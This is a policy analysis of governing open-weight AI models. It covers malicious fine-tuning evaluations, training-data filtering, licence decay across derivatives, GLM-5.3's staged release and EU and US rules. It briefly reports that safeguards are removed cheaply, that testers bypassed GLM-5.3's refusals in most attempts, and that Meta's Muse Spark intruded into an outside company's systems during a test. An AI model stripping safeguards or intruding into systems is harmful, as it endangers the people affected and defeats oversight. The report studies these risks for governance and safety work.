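The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite being trained specifically for this. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, but would not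 advance them substantially. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers did not give the other open models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably understated those models' worst case and overstated the extra risk from gpt-oss. The standard itself is easier to criticize. If a developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what people can already download, each rival's release makes the standard easier to meet. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases even when each seems acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes OpenAI's approach as a moving target that depended on the company's internal rules and had no outside oversight.

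The last part of that complaint is slightly too strong, as OpenAI invited outsiders, including METR, to criticize the methods before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. Of the six it considered most urgent, METR counted five as carried out, including one to correct a biology test that had overstated the models' performance.

But the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one passage at the company's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

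METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Anyone can now download gpt-oss and repeat much of the study, but they still won't know what result would have led OpenAI to keep the model closed. This may matter more to a government, because OpenAI could use the same thresholds to decide what to do with its next open model.

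Even with these limits, the study gave outsiders an estimate of the worst case before the release decision was final, which they could not have got from the weights on release day. Transformer reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable evaluations. A government could test those models itself, but it would have to start from scratch and would finish after the release.

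### Evaluations suited to open release

Other researchers have argued that tests like OpenAI's should be normal for capable open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers and researchers designed most existing evaluations for closed models, and that these evaluations miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" of open-weight models. They reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

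Casper helped write both this proposal and the article in The Wire China. The two are compatible because rival governments may be able to check an open-weight model without trusting its developer, even if only the developer can check it in time. The review suggests that few developers are doing these checks, at least in public.

Asking every open developer for a study like OpenAI's would make little sense. A volunteer who adapts a small model for Yoruba speakers can't spend millions of dollars simulating an attacker, and the result would rarely matter. Tse and colleagues propose scaling the testing to the model's abilities. A release that exceeded the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matched them would get a standard set of tests, and one well below the frontier would get a simplified evaluation. They would also have developers test again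 after any important change to the training data, training method or tools.

The framework's example of a careful release is GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, which helped write the framework, so the praise deserves some caution. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled conditions. It then offered wider access through a hosted service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still fix them. Z.ai could also invite a government institute to join the early testers and still publish the weights.

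## Which safety promises can a developer keep once others control the model?

An open developer can keep any safety promise that it carries out in full before it publishes the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model and show the results to a government. It can't keep a promise to monitor how people use the model, or to withdraw it if something goes wrong, because it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. The voluntary agreements include both kinds of promise, so an open developer that signs one may be making promises it can't keep.

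### What changes at release

Moonshot could delete Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, but existing copies would keep working. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model, and offering a safer replacement can lead people to stop using it sooner. A replacement should work for ordinary users, but not for someone who wants the old version because it is dangerous.

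The developer can also no longer see how people use the model. Tse and colleagues point out that it can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, except on a service it runs itself.

Fixes reach only the people who install them. If Alibaba corrected a flaw in Qwen, the makers of more than 170,000 derivatives would each have to decide whether to adopt the new version, and many would have to repeat their fine-tuning to do so. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Some people weaken them by accident, because even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

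*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a safety evaluation covers only one version of a model. A model that passed may have derivatives that would have failed, and no mechanism exists for testing derivatives before people use them. As people modify the derivatives in turn, the models in use differ more and more from the one the developer tested.

| Usual promise | What an open developer can do |
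|---|---|
| Test the model against risk thresholds | Keep the promise in full, before release |
| Leave hazardous material out of the training data | Keep the promise in full, before training |
| Publish test results and safety plans | Keep the promise in full |
| Give governments or defenders early access | Keep the promise in full, by holding back the weights |
| Make the model refuse dangerous requests | Keep the promise for the unmodified model only |
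| Label AI-generated content | Build in a label, which users can remove |
| Report incidents | Report the ones it hears about |
| Fix flaws found later | Offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Monitor use and ban abusers | Do so on its own hosted service only |
| Withdraw a model that proves too dangerous | Stop further downloads from its own page |

The central promise of the Seoul pledge is not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. If testers find after release that a closed model exceeds them, the company can still take it offline. An open developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded, so it has good reason to leave a wider margin for error when deciding whether to release a model.

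### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned whatever was in its training data. Removing dangerous material from the data before training might be more durable, since an attacker who removed the model's refusals would get a model with less dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research organisation EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach skills relevant to biological weapons.

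The filter has up to two stages. A program first looks for terms from a list that another AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small classifier decides whether to remove it. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. For the main body of text, the team used only the word list and removed 8.42% of the documents. For a final training stage of 50 billion tokens, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents, with the list and classifier together, which removed 4.96%.

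The team then measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons work. The filtered models did much worse on it than the unfiltered one, but no worse on unrelated subjects. The team also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

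The resistance is impressive mainly in comparison with those earlier safeguards. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating computation, training a model this small on 300 million tokens would take a server with eight H100s about an hour. The models were also much less capable than frontier models. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed.

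O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood the most thorough attacks.

Filtering training data may also work better for some dangers than others. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the release policy of the American AI company Thinking Machines, much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. Developers could leave those documents out without affecting ordinary use. Hacking seems harder to separate, because it draws on the programming skill that customers are paying for.

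Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute nevertheless rate data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which outsiders have full access to the model and can test its worst-case behavior. The institute took part in the filtering study, so its opinion isn't fully independent, but no other safeguard has stronger evidence. Only the first developer can keep a promise to filter, because someone who fine-tunes a model such as Qwen starts with whatever Alibaba left in.

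### How long a use restriction lasts

Along with the weights, a developer can also publish a model card that reports what the tests found and a licence or use policy that forbids harmful uses. These documents stay with the original model, but people who modify the model have to copy them to the new version.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant rights too broad to allow limits on use. About 21% of the models it covers carry a use policy, mostly through a custom licence. The paper also argues, based on 500 Hugging Face model cards, that the usual formats often fail to warn later developers about safety problems particular to open-weight models.

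Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long restrictions last. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified more than a million links between a model and the one it came from. They started with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps, where each step is a published alteration of a model, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

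The share of descendants still showing a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share left after h steps is roughly

R(h) = 2^(−h / 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The pattern was similar for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records what terms applied to a model. After seven steps, this was possible for only 9% of models. They call this limit the "governance horizon", the point where at least 80% of descendants lack enough evidence to decide. The problem begins earlier, however. Outsiders could determine the terms for only 38% of models after a single step, and most derivatives are only a few steps from an original.

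The main cause is missing paperwork. Another is merging, which means combining several models whose terms may conflict. When only some of the parent models were restricted, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models might explain part of it.

Openness alone does not seem to explain why restrictive licence terms weaken. In PyPI, the main public library of Python software, such terms also weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off. Software packages list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities, but it has no record of the parent's licence terms unless someone writes one.

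Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in the missing licences. Automatically copying the parent's terms did not move the horizon until it covered more than half of the affected models, because many model families have no stated terms to copy. Requiring a definite declaration worked better. When this covered three-quarters of the affected models, the horizon moved from seven steps to about twenty on average, though the result varied a lot between simulations. Under this requirement, a model with no known terms counts as restricted by default, which would tidy the records but might impose limits its maker never chose.

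The study covers one platform at one moment, and it measures whether restrictions are visible, not whether anyone obeys them. Omitting a legal duty from a derivative's page does not end that duty, and under EU law, someone who changes a model enough can even take on a provider's duties. But a government usually cannot rely on Alibaba's model card to inform the users of a fourth-generation derivative.

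### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face and ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart, are the only parties that see many derivative models in one place. They can ask uploaders to name the model they started from, require users to identify themselves before downloading, and take down files. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring of use to shift to these platforms and to companies that run the models for others, since the original developer can no longer do either.

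Platforms have already used some of these powers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited the underlying project's licence. A platform can therefore enforce the original developer's terms against people who modify its model. The example also suggests that platforms could misuse this power to remove models that are politically awkward rather than hazardous.

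Taking a model down does not affect copies that people have already downloaded and can upload elsewhere. Hosting platforms would also need a way to choose which of millions of models to examine. They seem better placed to record which models each one was derived from. This does not require them to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it would let a warning about one model reach the makers of its derivatives.

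### The release of GLM-5.3

A developer can keep control of a model for longer through staged release, which means limiting access for a period before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after the model turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the leading closed models. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, but the two best closed models scored 78% and 76.5%.

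*GLM-5.3*, the model card, describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. However, Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The speed may have surprised Z.ai, but the company chose to develop this ability, and it could have reduced the risk more reliably by leaving out some of that practice than by adding safeguards later.

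Z.ai told different groups different things:

| Recipient | What Z.ai provided |
|---|---|
| Chinese universities and security firms | The model itself, to test on real software |
| Selected security partners | Access in controlled conditions during the two weeks |
| Paying subscribers | A hosted version, from 14 August |
| Makers of affected software | Private notice of the flaws that the tests had found |
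| The public | Benchmark scores, a list of disclosed flaws and, on 28 August, the weights |

The early testers included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). All the named testers are Chinese, and none is a government testing institute. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. The model card gives detailed capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation that justified the delay. Outsiders therefore know that Z.ai tested the model for two weeks, but not what it found or what result would have made it delay the release further.

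SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers could use GLM-5.3 on the day it was announced, so only the weights were delayed. The hosted version had protections that a downloaded copy need not have. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and say the model was trained to reject malicious tasks.

Two weeks probably changed the risk only slightly. The tests had uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. By the announcement, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest under embargo while it notified the projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Some projects may have fixed serious flaws before 28 August, but it is unlikely that most did, or that all their users had installed the fixes.

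Work on the safeguards would have had less effect, because it protects only people who use the model as released. The work may also have been limited. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so they have an interest in this result. But Z.ai itself admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

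Z.ai's two-week delay looks short compared with the other delays in this field. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws over the following months. UK AISI estimated that open models usually trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Defenders facing GLM-5.3 therefore got most of their warning from the earlier closed model, and Z.ai's delay added perhaps a tenth to it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also notes that, unlike Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

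The cost of hardware and the benefits to defenders are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calculates that even the most heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes. An attacker who can afford suitable hardware could already have paid for a commercial AI service, although a commercial provider can screen requests and close accounts, which no provider can do with a private copy. Defenders also benefit from using a model without a provider's restrictions. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

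Z.ai also kept one unusual form of control. KIberblick reports that the licence requires hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before they offer the model commercially. This may influence how a few big companies protect the model, but it doesn't cover small hosts or private users. By early September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

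### Lower thresholds and three zones

Three months after the release, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Its central recommendation is to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. A company that hosts its model can tolerate some hacking skill because it can screen requests and ban abusers. An open developer can't rely on either safeguard, so the same level of skill may put its model over the limit.

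Tse and colleagues weigh four factors:

- where people will run the model, and under what oversight
- who might misuse it
- what it can do with its safeguards removed
- how well society could withstand the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth. The factors have no numerical scale and developers combine them by judgement, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same model. The fourth factor also makes the answer depend on place and time. A country whose hospitals have up-to-date software can withstand a model that is better at hacking than a country whose hospitals don't, but an open release gives both countries the same weights on the same day.

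The developer should judge what the model could do after a capable team had modified it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues explain that even if few people have the skill or money to remove the safeguards, one well-equipped group can do it and share the result for ordinary users to download. The developer should therefore test a range of modified versions and give auditors full access to the weights. The test results put the model in one of three zones.

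| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

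If a developer discovers only after releasing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the framework provides no way to reverse the release. The remaining measures, such as hospitals patching their systems, are left to everyone else.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but they don't say which zone it was in. In August it looked like a yellow case, with access limited while testing continued. To publish the weights without restrictions under the green rule, Z.ai would have had to conclude that even a maliciously modified GLM-5.3 posed an acceptable risk. A delay gives the developer time to learn more about the risk and society time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model less capable or keep attackers from obtaining it. The framework would be easier to apply if it specified how much learning or preparation is enough to move a model from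 yellow to green.

### Thinking Machines' policy

The American company Thinking Machines has a similar policy, whose main rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The company might first offer a model to a few users on a monitored service, then to the public on the same service, and only later for download. The policy came out about two weeks after the company's first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company released Inkling's weights in July 2026 but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing.

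One stage of release lets customers fine-tune the model while the company keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers get much of the flexibility of an open model, and the company can still watch for abuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. The company need not ever release the weights, but a model it holds back today might become safe to release as defences improve.

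Thinking Machines ran its own tests of Inkling for dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for instance, tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. These versions were about as capable as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk.

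That conclusion has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss, because the standard changes with each competitor's release. Thinking Machines accepts that it will need a different approach as its models near the frontier. It promises a more detailed framework later, but has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready.

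Its disclosures about Inkling were also uneven. The company named its outside testers and summarised their findings, which is more than many open developers do. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than usual for an American AI company and the training data document almost empty.

### Rules written by the people they apply to

Both documents come from companies that want to publish weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Z.ai's partner, Concordia AI, had praised the release of GLM-5.3 in August. As far as the researcher knew, it was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Thinking Machines described its policy only after Inkling was out. A sceptic could reasonably say that each company presented what it had already done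 as a standard.

The reply is that somebody has to write the first version, and open developers know which promises they can keep. Governments have mostly not tried, and closed developers have their own interests, as Anthropic does in its criticism of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues also accept points inconvenient for Z.ai. They hold open models to a stricter threshold than closed ones, treat refusals as easy to remove, and say that some models should stay unpublished. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance* and has argued for stricter evaluation of open-weight models, gave them feedback. These are signs of good faith, and critics can now measure Z.ai's next release against a text the company helped write.

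The new framework came 21 months after the deadline for the one Z.ai promised at Seoul and covers much of the same ground. However, it makes recommendations to the whole industry rather than promises on Z.ai's behalf, and it does not commit Z.ai to hold back any particular model. Tse and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the most capable releases, but they leave the final decision to the developer, whose competitors may be about to publish something similar.

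## Do laws and national testing programmes reach open developers where pledges do not?

Laws cover some open developers that stayed out of the voluntary pledges, but these are mostly large companies. The European Union's rules go furthest, and its officials have used them to question Chinese developers. Nearly all of today's open-weight models fall below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws, and the US government has left open-weight models out of its testing programme. No law can retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

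### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a provider can be a person or an organisation, inside or outside the EU, and can give the model away free. In principle, the Act therefore covers the basement developers Thacker describes.

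In practice, the European Commission's guidelines exclude most open developers. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, which would take a server with eight H100 chips about a year. Covenant-72B, trained on volunteers' servers, exceeds this threshold at an estimated 4.8 × 10^23 operations, while Pluralis-8B, trained mostly on consumer graphics chips, is below it.

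The Act has lighter rules for models under a free and open-source licence:

| Duty of the provider | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
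| Have a policy on complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model for systemic risks and reduce them | Does not apply | Required |
| Report serious incidents | Does not apply | Required |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Does not apply | Required |

This division makes sense for an ordinary open-source model because officials can test the published model themselves but still need the developer to describe its training data.

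The licence must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer loses the exemption by charging for it. Many open-weight models have stricter terms, such as Mistral Large 2, which was licensed only for research. Chinese developers are more likely to qualify than American ones. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

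Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might fail the test because it makes large hosting companies pass a security review. A developer that sets conditions on how others run its model could therefore face more paperwork than one that sets none.

### When an open model loses the exemption

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting all stages of training. A provider that knows it is developing such a model must notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and its guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

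The usual formula for estimating training compute roughly shows which open-weight models exceed the EU's threshold, and which exceed the higher threshold that California and New York use.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline | No |
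| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The figure for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. But K3 would exceed the EU's threshold with only 16 trillion, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. V4-Pro falls 3% short, but the estimate leaves out post-training, which may well make up the difference. The Act's strictest rules seem to cover at least some of the leading Chinese open models, while the non-profit and university models keep the exemption unless the Commission designates them.

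### People who modify a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a published model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If they can't find out how much computation the original took, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only what they changed.

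Few people will ever fine-tune a model enough to become a provider under these rules. With DeepSeek-V3, that would take a developer with eight H100s about 11 years. Almost all makers of Qwen derivatives are therefore outside the rules.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little. The rule makes more sense as a way to spare hobbyists excessive paperwork. A lower threshold would cover thousands of people who had only trained a model on legal vocabulary, and the Commission would struggle to read their submissions.

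### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the mandatory duties behind the Code.

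According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include Anthropic and four companies that publish the weights of some of their models: Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, also included IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Pleias, a French company that publishes its training data. Meta publicly refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on that list.

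The Code suits open release better than the G7's code of conduct does, because its signatories promise to guard a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. The Code also complicates the record of broken promises, because companies that sign it give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where this would help reduce risk. By June 2026, Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but it may have given European officials information that it has not made public.

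### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, as the European Commission explains, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For an open developer with little revenue, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

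The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), but the Commission has not published the list.

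The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring of models after they reach the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not said what monitoring it would accept from an open developer whose users mostly run the model outside the developer's own systems.

The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Under a pledge, both steps could only have been requested. The Commission was still reviewing the answers in October, and a request for information does not mean that a company broke the law. Providers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4.

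European bodies have started testing Chinese open-weight models without asking for special access. The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs them on its own secure computers to compare them with American and European models, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is trying out several, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The two bodies are also supposed to build a shared testing platform. Testing, combined with the power to demand documents, could give the EU both measurements of a model's abilities and the developer's own account of its risks.

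### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns much of the Seoul pledge into law. It covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

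Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outsiders took part in those assessments. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar after amendments. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

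Neither law exempts open-weight models, but the thresholds have almost the same effect as an exemption. To reach 10^26 operations with a model of K3's design, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Companies like OpenAI and Google probably train closed models above the threshold, so they must publish frameworks. But they don't have to write a report for a smaller model whose weights they give away, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

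### The American testing programme

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up voluntary testing for models that are very good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval, and it does not mention open weights.

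On 4 August, officials told AI companies in a closed meeting that the resulting framework left out open-weight models. News reports differed on which countries' models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that the exemption was for American companies. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that it covered Chinese ones. *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, described the exemption as general and mentioned Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also drew no distinction by country.

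The framework most likely exempts all open-weight models. The reports emphasise different countries but do not contradict one another, and Ramkumar's description largely supports this reading: only makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would submit them, which excludes Chinese models whether open or closed. The evidence comes from anonymous sources because the White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

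The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an open-weight model could face review later if its abilities improved sharply, though by then its weights might already be public.

### Reasons for the exemption, and objections to it

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the official process. Politico's reporters described a second consideration, that open models did not yet match the leading closed ones. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability supports this.

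But a gap in ability is a weak reason to exempt all open-weight models. The NSA's threshold already excludes models that are poor at hacking, so the exemption matters only for open-weight models good enough to cross it. One may do so soon. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came much closer than K3 had to the leading closed models at hacking.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces the decision partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he objects that the campaign also won an exemption from safety checks. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2,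 and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that model less for that reason.

That example is persuasive, and Meta's plan makes early testing more valuable, because the company could not withdraw the model afterwards. MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. Users can strip them from open models, but he argues that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for example by training another model on its answers. That takes far more work than fine-tuning a downloaded file, though, and the provider has a chance to notice. A better reason to test open models is to learn what they can do without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

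Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free open ones, so a rule that slowed open releases would help its business. But the proposal would also bind Anthropic, and it would not let a company escape testing by publishing a model's weights, as the current framework does. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a permanent testing law that would cover only the most advanced American models.

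The government probably loses little information about Chinese models through the exemption. DeepSeek was never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model for a month, and American officials can download the weights once they are public. The government loses more by exempting American developers such as Nvidia and Meta, which would have found it awkward to refuse. MacCarthy thinks the programme is voluntary "in name only" because companies that stay out risk export controls or some other intervention.

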